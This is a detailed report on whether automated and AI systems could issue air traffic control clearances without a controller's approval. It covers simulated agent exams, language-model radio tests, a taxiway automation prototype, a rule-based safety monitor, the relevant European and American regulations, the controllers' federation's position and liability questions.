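The tools in service help a controller choose a clearance, but none of them sends one by itself.

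The timetable is also uncertain. In 2019 the centre sketched how its control room might divide basic and complex traffic in December 2028. In the European master plan for air traffic management, which de Rooij summarises, computers do not take all decisions within a limited scope until 2045. Maastricht could reach that stage earlier by starting with a few aircraft at night, but it would first need to make a safety case for those flights and establish who is liable when no controller has approved the clearance.

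## Tests of AI agents that issue clearances themselves

Maastricht wants to automate the simplest flights first and leave the rest to controllers. Other researchers have tested how well a program can do the whole job by putting it in control of every aircraft in a simulated sector or on a simulated airport's taxiways. These programs, often called AI agents, choose and issue instructions without anyone's approval.

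### A trainee controller's exam

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a "digital twin" of British airspace, a simulation that allows for uncertainty in how real aircraft fly. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used the twin to give two agents the practical exams from NATS's first course for new controllers. Human students spend five months on the course and work through about 30 simulator exercises in Medway, a fictional sector.

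One agent, Hawk, follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, plans a path of points and levels for each flight, then keeps adjusting the paths to make them safer and more efficient.

Each agent controlled three half-hour exercises that the project had kept out of the training material. An instructor watched each exercise and graded each competency on a four-point scale. A certified assessor then read the three reports together and marked each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate needs a satisfactory mark in every competency to pass.

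| Agent and date of exam | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Coordination here meant delivering aircraft to the next sector at the agreed level. Falcon did this well because its developers had made the exit conditions a fixed requirement. Hawk missed three exit levels in January. Its developers then changed it to give exit levels more priority, detect conflicts sooner and position aircraft earlier.

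Neither agent passed safety, although the assessor noted in both cases that the aircraft stayed separated. Students on the course must *ensure* separation, which means that the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller gives no further instructions.

Suppose an agent predicts that IVB995 will climb through flight level 360 well before it crosses DJK0905, and clears it straight to 380. If the climb goes as predicted, the aircraft never come close. An instructor could still mark this as an error, because a slow climb would bring them too close unless someone stepped in. Clearing IVB995 to 350 until the two have passed keeps them 1,000 feet apart however slowly it climbs. The assessor counted six failures of this kind by Hawk, and one case in which Hawk issued an unsafe clearance and gave headings only afterwards.

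This standard matters for unchecked clearances because a controller may have to take over when the program fails. If every clearance is safe without another message, the aircraft will stay separated for a while after the failure. But if a clearance needed a further instruction three minutes later to stay safe, the controller is left with a conflict. Counting losses of separation, as NASA did in its simulations, would have given both agents a perfect score.

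The grades depend on judgement, so the researchers also had at least seven instructors grade the same 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was moderate (Kendall's W = 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people.

In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, the NATS researcher Richard Cannon attributed the first failure to processing power rather than the agent's method. The developers had limited how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. That could explain weak planning, but it explains the safety failure less convincingly, because Hawk failed on safety again after its planning had improved.

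### What a pass would allow

The exam left out two of the course's six competencies, communication and human factors, and simplified the other four after 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. Agents sent instructions through software and could send several at once. They did not have to speak, listen to read-backs or take turns on a radio frequency. Agreements with neighbouring sectors were fixed in advance, so agents did not have to negotiate them.

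Agents also did not have to verify the height that an arriving aircraft's transponder reports. A wrong height can mislead both a program and a controller, so an agent could pass without showing that it can handle one of the hardest problems in the safety case.

A human student who passes moves on to more training rather than to live traffic. Similarly, a pass would justify giving an agent harder tests, with bad weather, unusual requests and faulty data, but not letting it send clearances unchecked.

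Three exercises are also a very small sample. If an agent passed all three, the calculation behind the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 63 per cent on its failure rate in similar exercises. Instructors can reasonably infer more about a student because they know how people learn and what good technique usually leads to. Nobody has comparable experience with Hawk, which might handle one crossing well and fail on a slightly different one.

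Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exercises, so Hawk probably repeated the same ones on its second attempt. The developers had read the assessor's comments by then, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how Hawk would perform in new traffic.

The simulator was accurate enough for the exam, but perhaps not for measuring rare errors. The researchers replayed students' clearances in it and accepted differences of up to 500 feet and 2.5 miles from the college's own simulator. Over 92 per cent of aircraft stayed within those limits, and most were much closer. Differences that size would seldom remove a conflict an examiner had planned, but they could easily change whether two aircraft pass 4 or 6 miles apart.

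### Language models that sound like controllers

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to talk to pilots, which Hawk and Falcon did not need. The researchers gave nine language models the pilot's radio calls from a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay and asked each model to reply as the controller.

The pilot's side was a fixed transcript of 36 calls. The software passed the model one call at a time, together with its instructions and the conversation so far. The researchers varied three things:

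- the instructions, in five versions from a few lines to a long list of rules;
- whether the model also received a complete transcript from another flight as an example;
- whether the conversation so far contained the model's own replies or the real controller's.

They ran every combination three times with each model, which produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies. They first scored how closely the wording matched the real controller's, using ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when more of the same words appear in the same order. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the example and the real controller's earlier replies, scored 0.31. This score is not the share of replies that were correct, because a controller can often give a correct instruction in different words.

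Another model, GPT-5.5, graded 4,500 of the replies on a scale of 1 to 5. The tested models averaged about 4.1 for both proper call sign use and brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. These averages overstate the models' performance, because GPT-5.5 graded only the 25 replies from each combination that most resembled the real controller's.

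A human expert regraded 180 replies and gave higher marks than GPT-5.5 did, with 3.79 for correctness compared with 2.89. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which may have influenced the expert's own. Both gave their highest marks for call signs and their lowest or near-lowest for correctness.

The wrong replies included the following kinds.

| Situation | Wrong reply | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
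| Pilot waiting at the runway calls the tower | Sends the pilot back to the ground controller | The aircraft does not get its take-off clearance |
| Pilot already in the air checks in | Gives taxi instructions | The instruction makes no sense in flight |
| Pilot needs the next frequency | Invents one | The pilot may lose contact |
| Pilot reads back an altitude limit near the end of a sector | Says only "Roger" | The pilot does not learn whom to call next |
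| Earlier replies contain wind or pressure values | Adds invented values | A wrong altimeter setting can put the aircraft at the wrong height |

The American ground system sends altimeter settings without separate approval because it copies a measurement. A language model could make one up, so its messages need a check that the existing system's do not, even though the two may look identical in the cockpit.

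The models performed worse with longer instructions. With the example included, the average ROUGE-L score fell from 0.244 with the shortest instructions to 0.159 with the longest. Some models kept repeating "Roger" because each one in the conversation made the next more likely. Replacing the models' earlier replies with the real controller's raised the score for the longest instructions to 0.224.

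Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute the loop to instructions that restricted the models too tightly. But errors in the instructions also contributed. They told the model to answer "Roger" to more than a dozen kinds of call, including a pilot's read-back of "at or below 1400". The real controller answered that call by ending radar service and sending the pilot to Hayward tower, so a model that obeyed the rule gave the wrong reply. The result is good evidence that people can write wrong rules for language models, though only weak evidence that detailed rules always make the models worse.

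The models also worked without a radar picture or any knowledge of other traffic, so they lacked the information needed to choose some of the right instructions. Ghazanfari and colleagues expect more progress from connecting models to live data than from giving them better instructions. They recommend keeping current models out of the control loop and using them to draft routine messages, support training or screen recordings.

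Stronger models have appeared since the nine in this test, and would probably score better. But the test covered only one small aircraft flying by visual rules, so higher scores would be little evidence of whether the models could keep aircraft apart. The test is more useful as a warning about controller validation, because a fluent message with the right call sign gives a busy controller fewer reasons to look for a wrong number.

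### Taxiing aircraft can stop

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) chose the ground controller's job for full automation because an aircraft on a taxiway, unlike one in flight, can stop when something goes wrong (Nöhren, Schaper and Tyburzy, *Towards Full ATC Automation for Aircraft Ground movement*). A program that makes mistakes is easier to supervise if it can safely stop traffic while someone sorts out the problem.

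The AutoTraMICS prototype manages taxiing aircraft in a simulation of a slightly altered Hamburg Airport. It finds the shortest route for each aircraft, then looks for conflicts. To remove them, it tries different combinations of routes, speeds and waiting times, keeps the better ones and varies them again. Finally, it sends each crew instructions, such as to push back, taxi along named taxiways or hold position.

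In the version for tests with controllers, a person still clears aircraft onto and across runways. A coloured ring appears around an aircraft 30 seconds before the program sends it an instruction. If the program changes a route, the controller has ten seconds to reject the change before it takes effect, an arrangement called management by exception.

The route search does not always work. Sometimes the traffic is too complex for the program to find a conflict-free plan in the time available, though it often succeeds on a second or third attempt. If an unresolved conflict is less than a minute away, the program tells one aircraft to stop:

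1. If one aircraft is parked and the other is moving, the parked one stays where it is.
2. If both are approaching a crossing, the one that will arrive first continues and the other stops.
3. If they are facing each other with no taxiway to escape by, both stop and the controller has to find a way out.

The head-on case is a deadlock, which a pilot can cause by taking a wrong turn. Stopping prevents a collision but does not resolve the deadlock, and aircraft behind may soon have to wait too.

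Stopping also takes time. At 20 knots an aircraft covers about 600 metres in a minute. If the message and the crew's response take 20 seconds, roughly 400 of those metres are left for braking. But the pilots in the ERASMUS simulation usually needed much longer than 20 seconds for a data link message. They would presumably react faster to an order to stop, but Nöhren and colleagues acknowledge that their system would need either something quicker than today's CPDLC or a computer voice on the radio.

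The prototype avoided several other problems because it ran in a simulator. It received accurate positions every second and reliable departure times, and the developers left out fuel trucks, buses and other vehicles. Nöhren and colleagues report that early tests went well, but they doubt that the system could ever run unsupervised, because its search cannot guarantee a conflict-free plan.

Trials with controllers were planned for June 2024 and were to include deliberate pilot mistakes. Schaper, Nöhren and colleagues (2024) presented *Validation of an automated ground movement management system* at a German aerospace congress that October, but DLR's public record of the talk contains no results.

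Aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait for a controller's decision, but ensured separation, the standard that Hawk failed, has a similar effect. If IVB995 levels off at flight level 350, below the crossing aircraft, it can stay there safely until a controller decides what to do next. Ensured separation is therefore a sensible requirement for any program that issues clearances by itself.

### One rule, from speech to alarm

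If agents make errors and people miss them, a provider might add a separate program to monitor both. Luvini and colleagues built one that checks radio calls and aircraft movements against formal rules, either in real time or from a recording.

One of its rules says that pilots must read back a descent instruction. For flight AZA545 and flight level 120, the rule is:

**G**(*instruction* → **F**≤30 *read-back*)

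**G** means "at every moment", the arrow means "if this happens, then", and **F**≤30 means "at some point within the next 30 seconds". So whenever the controller tells AZA545 to descend to 120, the crew must read back a descent to 120 within 30 seconds. ICAO requires the read-back, but the researchers chose the 30-second limit.

Suppose the crew misunderstand and read back 110.

1. At 0 seconds, the controller gives the instruction. Speech recognition turns the sound into text.
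2. A language model converts the text into a fixed form: speaker, controller; action, descend; aircraft, AZA545; level, 120.
3. The program matches the call sign to an aircraft on surveillance and adds the instruction to a timed record. The rule now expects a matching read-back.
4. At 8 seconds, the crew read back 110. The program records this, but it does not satisfy the rule, which needs 120.
5. Until 30 seconds have passed, the result is "inconclusive", because the crew could still correct themselves.
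6. Just after 30 seconds, the program raises an alarm that names the broken rule and shows the instruction behind it.

A controller should have corrected the crew at once. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute loses 550 feet in the 22 seconds between the wrong read-back and the alarm. The program also records whether a read-back matches its instruction, so a rule based on that record could trigger the alarm sooner.

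Luvini and colleagues first tested the logic on 1,495 artificial situations, and it gave the expected answer every time. Accuracy was lower on real speech. Human reviewers had found 12 violations, mostly of read-back rules, in three busy hours recorded at an airport near Pittsburgh. The most accurate version found 11 of the 12 (92 per cent) and raised three false alarms, so 79 per cent of its alarms were correct.

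The test included only 12 violations, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62 to nearly 100 per cent. The researchers also recommend a smaller, faster language model for live use, but it found only eight of the 12 violations and raised about six false alarms.

The researchers then replayed two accidents. For Überlingen, the program raised an alarm 31 seconds before the collision because the Tupolev was descending against its onboard advisory. However, the researchers had taken the advisories from the accident report and supplied them to the program. A ground monitor would need the aircraft to send them.

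The other accident was at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, when the crew of Comair flight 5191 took off from a runway that was too short, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. The program flagged the aircraft entering the wrong runway 35 seconds before impact and flagged the take-off 19 seconds before impact. The earlier alarm would have been far more useful because the aircraft was still moving slowly then.

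### Whether a monitor could replace approval

Like the altitude comparisons described earlier, these rules mainly test whether people follow procedures and aircraft do what their crews agreed to do, rather than whether the instruction was right.

| Error | Would the published rules raise an alarm? |
|---|---|
| The crew read back the wrong level | Yes, after the time limit |
| The crew agree to descend but do not start | Yes, after the time limit |
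| An aircraft enters a runway without permission | Yes, if its position is accurate |
| A program clears an aircraft through another's level | No, if the crew follow the clearance |
| A program fails to send a necessary instruction | No, because nothing starts the rule |
| A crew receive a descent by radio, read it back, then receive a conflicting climb | Not for the conflict itself |
| Surveillance shows the wrong height | Possibly not, because the false height may satisfy the rule |
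| Speech recognition garbles a call sign | Possibly not, because the program discards messages it cannot match |

The read-back alarm is also limited because it comes after the pilot has received the instruction. But a provider could use software to check machine-generated clearances against some rules before sending them. For example, a controller must not tell an aircraft to descend while its crew are following a resolution advisory, and software could check for this if the ground system had data on the advisory. Machine-generated messages would also be easier to check than speech because they have a fixed form and need no speech recognition.

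Developers could also add a rule that forbids any clearance leading to a conflict. The rule's logic would be simple, but to apply it the monitor would have to predict where aircraft will go, with the same uncertainty about climb rates as any other conflict detector. The monitor would then be the separate checker described in the discussion of formal proof, and the safety case would have to show that the monitor's predictions do not fail at the same time as the program's.

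The monitor is therefore a promising extra safeguard against misunderstandings between controllers and pilots. It could make clearances that no controller has checked somewhat safer, but it does not replace a controller's approval.

### What has reached live traffic

Project Bluebird planned to test an agent on live data in 2026. Karp and Iannotta reported in the magazine *Aerospace America* that flight data would leave the Swanwick control centre through a one-way connection, and that the agent would send its instructions only to aircraft in the digital twin. The project's researchers would then compare its work with that of the controllers on duty.

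This would avoid one weakness of ordinary shadow mode, in which a program's instructions never take effect. If the simulated aircraft follow the agent's instructions, a poor decision can cause further problems, as it would in real traffic. But their positions will gradually diverge from those of the real aircraft, so the result will depend more and more on the accuracy of the simulation.

The project had already let an agent control recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above. In January 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues) still described the live shadow trial as an aim. The project does not appear to have published results from the trial since.

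DLR has also tested a digital radar controller that works alongside a person. The announcement *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* reports that European controllers safely handled up to 125 per cent of a sector's declared capacity in validation exercises. That is well above the 80 per cent in DLR's 2023 trial of single-controller work, but the announcement gives no count of losses of separation or other errors.

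AI has come closest to changing real flight paths in a British trial with Google to reduce contrails, the clouds that form behind aircraft and can warm the climate. Some flights in the Shanwick oceanic airspace are due to change altitude during the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. ABC News' *The UK and Google test changes to flight paths* (2026) puts the number in the hundreds. AI models will identify where a change would help. ATI, Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute, says the changes will go through standard air traffic control channels, so controllers would presumably still check them against other traffic.

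| System | Most realistic use so far | Has it sent clearances to real aircraft by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk and Falcon | Simulated training exercises | No |
| Project Bluebird's London agent | Recorded traffic; live shadow trial planned | No |
| Language models | Transcript of one flight | No |
| AutoTraMICS | Airport simulator | No |
| DLR's digital radar controller | Validation exercises with controllers | No |
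| Luvini and colleagues' monitor | Recorded traffic | No, it only raises alarms |
| Contrail models | Altitude changes on real flights, planned from winter 2026–27 | No, the changes go through air traffic control |
| SMART | In service for traffic flow | No, it advises staff |

SMART, which Air Space Intelligence builds for the FAA, is the only one of these systems in routine use. None of the agents that choose clearances themselves yet has a record on live traffic that a provider could use in a safety case.

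## What the rules and the controllers' federation require

A program could send clearances without a controller checking them only where the law allowed it, even if the program had a long, clean record on live traffic. Most of the relevant rules were written before this idea arose. They make a control centre or tower responsible for issuing clearances, but leave open whether a person there must approve each one.

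### A control unit or a person

ICAO is the United Nations agency whose standards countries base their own aviation rules on. Its *Annex 11* (2018) contains the standards for air traffic services, and its *Air Traffic Management* (2016), better known as Doc 4444, adds detailed procedures.

Annex 11 requires an air traffic control unit to "issue clearances and information for the purpose of preventing collision". Doc 4444 defines a clearance as permission to proceed "under conditions specified by an air traffic control unit", and a unit as an area control centre, an approach control unit or an airport tower. None of these is a person, so a literal reading would allow a computer at the Maastricht centre to issue a clearance on the centre's behalf.

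Other passages are written as if controllers are human. Annex 11 requires controllers to speak and understand the language used on the radio, and Doc 4444 defines CPDLC as communication "between controller and pilot". A lawyer could argue that a message no controller has seen isn't CPDLC. But Doc 4444 also describes a CPDLC message as information exchanged between "an airborne system and its ground counterpart", and American ground systems already send some messages without the controller's knowledge.

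These provisions are best read as neither requiring controller validation nor clearly authorising its removal. Their drafters probably had no reason to decide the question, because only people could work out a clearance at the time. In 2019 EUROCONTROL still listed ICAO's regulations, legality, liability, oversight and certification among the matters it had to assess before using ARGOS at a high level of automation.

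Sector validation has even less support in the text. Annex 11 puts each flight under the control of only one unit at a time, which would normally stop a planning program at another centre from clearing it. But it leaves the transfer of responsibility between sectors within a unit to local instructions. A centre could therefore let a planner or a program clear an aircraft in another controller's sector without breaking the one-unit rule.

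Under Annex 11, a control unit must agree before it takes over a flight from another unit, but the two can arrange in advance that no answer means yes. This resembles management by exception, although another control unit, not a machine, proposes the transfer, and both sides know the usual terms.

The requirements for changing the system are firmer. A provider may make a significant safety-related change only after it has consulted users and an assessment has shown that the level of safety will be acceptable. If that level can't be expressed in numbers, the assessment may rely on operational judgement. Such judgement would be a weak basis for removing controller approval, because nobody yet has operational experience of such a program acting alone.

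### European rules on changes and equipment

In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2017/373 governs changes to a provider's "functional system", which includes its people, procedures and equipment. A provider planning a change has to notify the competent authority and assess the safety of the change. If the authority decides to review the assessment, the provider has to wait for approval. Ending controller validation would change all three parts of the system, so a provider could not present it as just a software update.

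Under the regulation, the system should normally be as safe after the change as before. A provider may argue that other benefits justify a permanent reduction in safety, but there is a lower limit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) restated this limit in a reply to comments on remotely operated control towers, saying that a change must not create "an unacceptable risk to the safety of the service".

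When a provider introduces automation in stages, the results of an earlier stage affect how hard a later one is to justify. Maastricht's plan has controllers approve proposals from ARGOS before the computer handles basic flights alone. If approval makes the centre safer than it is today, the last stage will have to match that higher standard, but it will be easier to justify if approval mostly adds work and delay.

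Ground equipment has its own rules, mainly in Regulation (EU) 2023/1768. EASA certifies equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots or helps keep aircraft apart. For some other equipment, such as surveillance systems, an approved manufacturer declares that the design complies. The least critical equipment needs only a statement of compliance. A program that sends clearances would almost certainly need a certificate, since it would be used to communicate with pilots and keep aircraft apart.

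EASA's *NPA 2025-10* (2025) proposed a regular update of the technical specifications behind these procedures. The provider still has to assess certified equipment itself, because equipment that meets its specification can be unsuitable for a particular sector. In 2023 Hendrickx expected Maastricht to certify ARGOS through the existing process.

### EASA's proposals and the AI Act

EASA is also writing rules for artificial intelligence. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

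- At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions.
- At Level 1, it helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide.
- At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight.
- At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA (2024) published its first guidance on the third of these, systems that "automatically take decisions under human oversight", in March 2024. In November 2025 the agency moved from guidance to rulemaking with a proposal, NPA 2025-07. It sets out specifications for trustworthy AI, including evidence about the training data, tests of how the system handles unusual inputs, explanations for users and a workable role for people. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal gives the industry technical guidance in line with the EU's requirements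 for high-risk AI. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2.

These specifications are general. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would build them into the regulations for each part of aviation. The regulations EASA intends to amend include 2017/373, the ground equipment rules and the rules on controllers' licences. EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent work did not mention a second proposal.

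EASA (2026) published a new draft of the guidance in June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft covers Level 3 and operations where the human user may be elsewhere or absent. It is exploratory and does not authorise anyone to run such a system.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, affects aviation mostly indirectly. Article 108 amends the main aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. The Act does not apply all of these requirements to aviation products. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the requirements.

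The requirements include human oversight, which means that people must be able to understand a high-risk system's limits, override it and stop it, but generally don't have to approve each output. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by face or other biometric data, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers therefore chose not to require advance approval for every high-risk system.

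A program might also not be covered by the AI rules. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, part of the European master plan for air traffic management, expects that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. A program like Hawk, which follows human-written rules, could be as dangerous as one based on machine learning and still fall outside rules for systems that learn from data. EASA's June draft adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, so later regulations may narrow this gap. The provider would need a safety case whether or not the AI rules applied.

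### Where the official scales drop the approval

The master plan has its own levels of automation, named after what the controller does. The table applies both scales to the climb of IVB995. It matches the levels by their descriptions, so the fit is approximate.

| How IVB995 gets its clearance | Master plan | EASA | Does a controller approve it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer shows the free levels and the controller chooses one | Level 1, "enhanced decision-maker" | Level 1 | The controller makes the decision |
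| The computer proposes 340 and the controller accepts or improves it | Level 2, "director" | Level 1, or 2 if the computer acts on the approval | Yes |
| The controller gives the flight to the computer, which sends "climb 340" and which the controller can override | Level 3, "supervisor" | Level 2 | No |
| The computer works alone and suggests a lower level of automation near the limits of its scope | Level 4, "safeguarder" | Level 3 | No |

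Under the master plan, controllers validate the computer's instructions up to level 2, but not at level 3. At level 2 the human "has the final say". At level 3 the controller decides which aircraft the computer guides and steps in when the computer's decision seems wrong.

EASA's scale has no such clear boundary. Its Level 2 covers automatic "decisions or actions" under oversight, which could include both a computer that sends a message after the controller accepts it and one that sends it while the controller watches. The label "Level 2" therefore doesn't show whether anyone checks a clearance before the pilot receives it, so a regulator would have to ask when the oversight takes place.

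SESAR JU expects European air traffic management to operate at level 0 of the master plan's scale in 2030, level 2 in 2035 and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. Controllers would therefore normally still make the final decision in 2035. The dates are goals for research and investment. They do not require a centre to automate, nor do they prevent it from making a safety case sooner.

### The American position in 2026

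American definitions also do not specify that a person has to approve the message. The FAA's manual for pilots, the *AIM* (2023), defines a clearance as an authorisation "by ATC", and federal regulations define air traffic control as a service.

The FAA's instructions to its controllers are more restrictive, because they make the sector team responsible for sending and answering CPDLC messages. Controllers must follow these instructions, but the FAA wrote them and can change them. The requirement that a controller send every climb instruction therefore seems to depend mainly on the FAA's procedures and equipment design.

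Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, whose department includes the FAA, described the government's intentions at a National Artificial Intelligence Association dinner on 15 September 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *Duffy*, he promised "a slow roll into the airspace" and AI that gives controllers information, such as routes around bad weather. According to the headline, AI will assist controllers, not replace them.

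Duffy's speech did not amend any regulation, so he or a successor could change the policy without breaking a rule. The speech probably indicates what the department wants to buy while it replaces old radars and radios, and SMART, which the FAA introduced six days later, fits that description. Duffy also spoke about the technology's initial use, and a promise not to *replace* controllers would still allow a computer to send some clearances without a controller checking them.

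### What IFATCA asks for, and the replies

The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) goes further than any of these rules. Its policy is that systems based on AI or machine learning should serve only as decision support and "shall not replace the decision" of the controller. IFATCA's *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) presents this alongside a 1991 policy on automation in general, which makes the controller "the key element" of the system. Together, the two policies rule out clearances that no controller has checked, of the kind NASA and Maastricht have studied. The federation cannot bind a provider or a regulator, but its members would have to work with any system that is introduced.

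IFATCA's main reason is that controllers have to deal with situations the designers did not foresee. Its policy is that a controller should always be able to manage the airspace safely if the tools fail. The best reply is that approval does not guarantee this ability. Approving each clearance would not have let NASA's controllers separate 60 aircraft by hand. Limiting traffic and issuing clearances that stay safe without a further message would do more to satisfy the policy. The reply is less convincing for controllers who no longer approve clearances and only monitor, since experiments on monitoring suggest that they will notice conflicts later.

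IFATCA also worries that automation could remove enough of the challenge controllers enjoy to leave them bored and discontented. This matters for safety as well as morale. Maastricht plans to address this by leaving the difficult flights to controllers. Reading and accepting hundreds of correct proposals is also boring, so the risk of boredom is a stronger reason not to have controllers supervise automation than it is to have them approve its messages.

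Another reason is that AI is hard to understand. IFATCA wants thorough training in how it works, and proposed in 2024 that controllers practise for automation failures at least once a year. But the federation acknowledges that controllers already use flight data systems without knowing in depth how these process data. Controllers might similarly rely on a program whose limits they know and whose performance others have tested. The comparison is limited, because flight data systems are not used to decide whether IVB995 may climb through another aircraft's level.

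Finally, IFATCA wants to protect controllers from blame for wrong data they could not check. That is fair, but it also weakens the case for approval, which adds no protection when the controller and the program have the same wrong data, though it can still stop other errors.

The federation is more flexible about emergencies. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026) discusses equipment that flies an aircraft when its pilots cannot. On some Airbus A350s, for example, the autopilot starts a rapid descent if the cabin loses pressure and the crew do not react to the alert within 15 seconds. Garmin's Autoland, made for smaller aircraft, selects an airport, announces its plan by radio and lands.

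IFATCA asks for training, early notice and enough time to move other traffic, but it does not ask for controllers to approve these manoeuvres. It also points out that ICAO has no standard phrase or message for announcing such an emergency. IFATCA's position is close to how aviation treats TCAS advisories, and it shows that the federation can accept an aircraft changing course without a controller's permission when waiting would be worse.

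### Who is liable for an unchecked clearance

Suppose a program clears IVB995 to climb through DJK0905's level, the crew swerve at the last moment, and passengers are hurt. Had a controller chosen the climb, the passengers' lawyers would first look for *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. If no controller saw the clearance, the lawyers may find no careless decision in the sector.

The *ALIAS Final Project Report*, from a project by European researchers, addresses how to divide liability among individual operators, service providers and the producers of the technology. Sartor, Contissa and colleagues (2013) presented the resulting tool, the Legal Case, which analysts can use to examine liability issues in an automated air traffic system.

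Maastricht applied the method to ARGOS with help from the consultancy Deep Blue, one of the two partners in ALIAS. Hendrickx reports that claims are expected to shift from operators, such as controllers, towards organisations and producers. The grounds for claims are also expected to shift from negligence to *defectiveness*, meaning that a product lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A centre that develops its own program may be liable as both service provider and producer.

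Both shifts are plausible, and earlier cases are consistent with them. After Überlingen, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide. Victims' families also brought a claim in Barcelona over alleged defects in TCAS. In 2010 the court of first instance found two of the alleged defects unproven, including a fault in the way the system reversed its advice. It accepted a third, that the pilot's guide did not make clear that an advisory takes priority over a conflicting instruction from a controller. The court awarded about $10.5 million for 30 deaths.

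The Barcelona judgment suggests that a producer's manual can matter as much as its code. The manual for a clearance program would have to state when the program may act alone, which failures it cannot detect and who should take over. A vague sentence about the controller "remaining responsible" could cause the same kind of trouble as the unclear TCAS rules.

Claiming that a product was defective helps injured passengers because they do not need to show that anyone was careless. But proving a defect in complex software can be hard, and one bad clearance may not be enough. A producer could argue that a program with one dangerous error in ten million clearances is safer than human controllers and therefore as safe as anyone can expect. A passenger could answer that a program should never clear an aircraft to climb through another's level when the correct data are available. The EU's revised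 product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software and lets courts presume a defect in some technically complex cases.

The State may also have to answer for the harm. In a presentation on Article 28 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO's rules, ICAO stated that outsourcing or privatising air navigation services does not release a State from its obligations. Claims for the harm depend mostly on national law. Vrbaski, in *Liability of Air Navigation Service Providers*, finds national law satisfactory in traditional arrangements but inadequate for services that cross borders. Maastricht controls traffic over four countries, so where two aircraft collide could affect who pays.

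### Approval under time pressure

A controller's approval can move some of the liability back to the controller. If the executive pressed "accept" before IVB995 climbed, the producer can argue that a qualified person reviewed the clearance and that the program only suggested it. The same software error may then look like a controller's negligence. A producer or provider could therefore want to keep the approval step even if it stopped very few errors.

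The controller is a safeguard only if there is time to check each clearance. In NASA's 2010 simulation, the aircraft in each sector received an average of 76 data link clearances an hour. A proper check means reading the level, finding the crossing traffic and considering the climb rate. If that takes 15 seconds, checking 76 clearances would take 19 minutes of every hour. Twice as many clearances would take 38 minutes, and the controller would still have to talk to pilots and watch for conflicts the program had missed.

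If the controller has only three seconds per message, they can read "380" but probably can't work out whether it is safe. The log will still show an approval with a name and a time. IFATCA's policy would protect a controller who could not verify the data, but it does not mention a controller who could have verified the data with more time.

EASA's paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and suggests that regulators ask whether the human's role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that an AI tool used by an aviation organisation may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but otherwise needs assurance that matches the risk. By that standard, a controller who hurriedly checks a clearance against the same radar data the program used has not verified it fully or independently. A provider should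 therefore not accept a less reliable program just because a controller will press a button to approve each clearance.

Providers could record how long controllers take to approve each proposal, and test in a simulator whether they catch deliberately inserted errors. They could also limit the number of proposals per hour, and let unanswered proposals lapse if the aircraft is safe on its existing clearance. If controllers still approve most of the inserted errors, the provider can't honestly count their approval as a safety barrier, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for the errors they miss.
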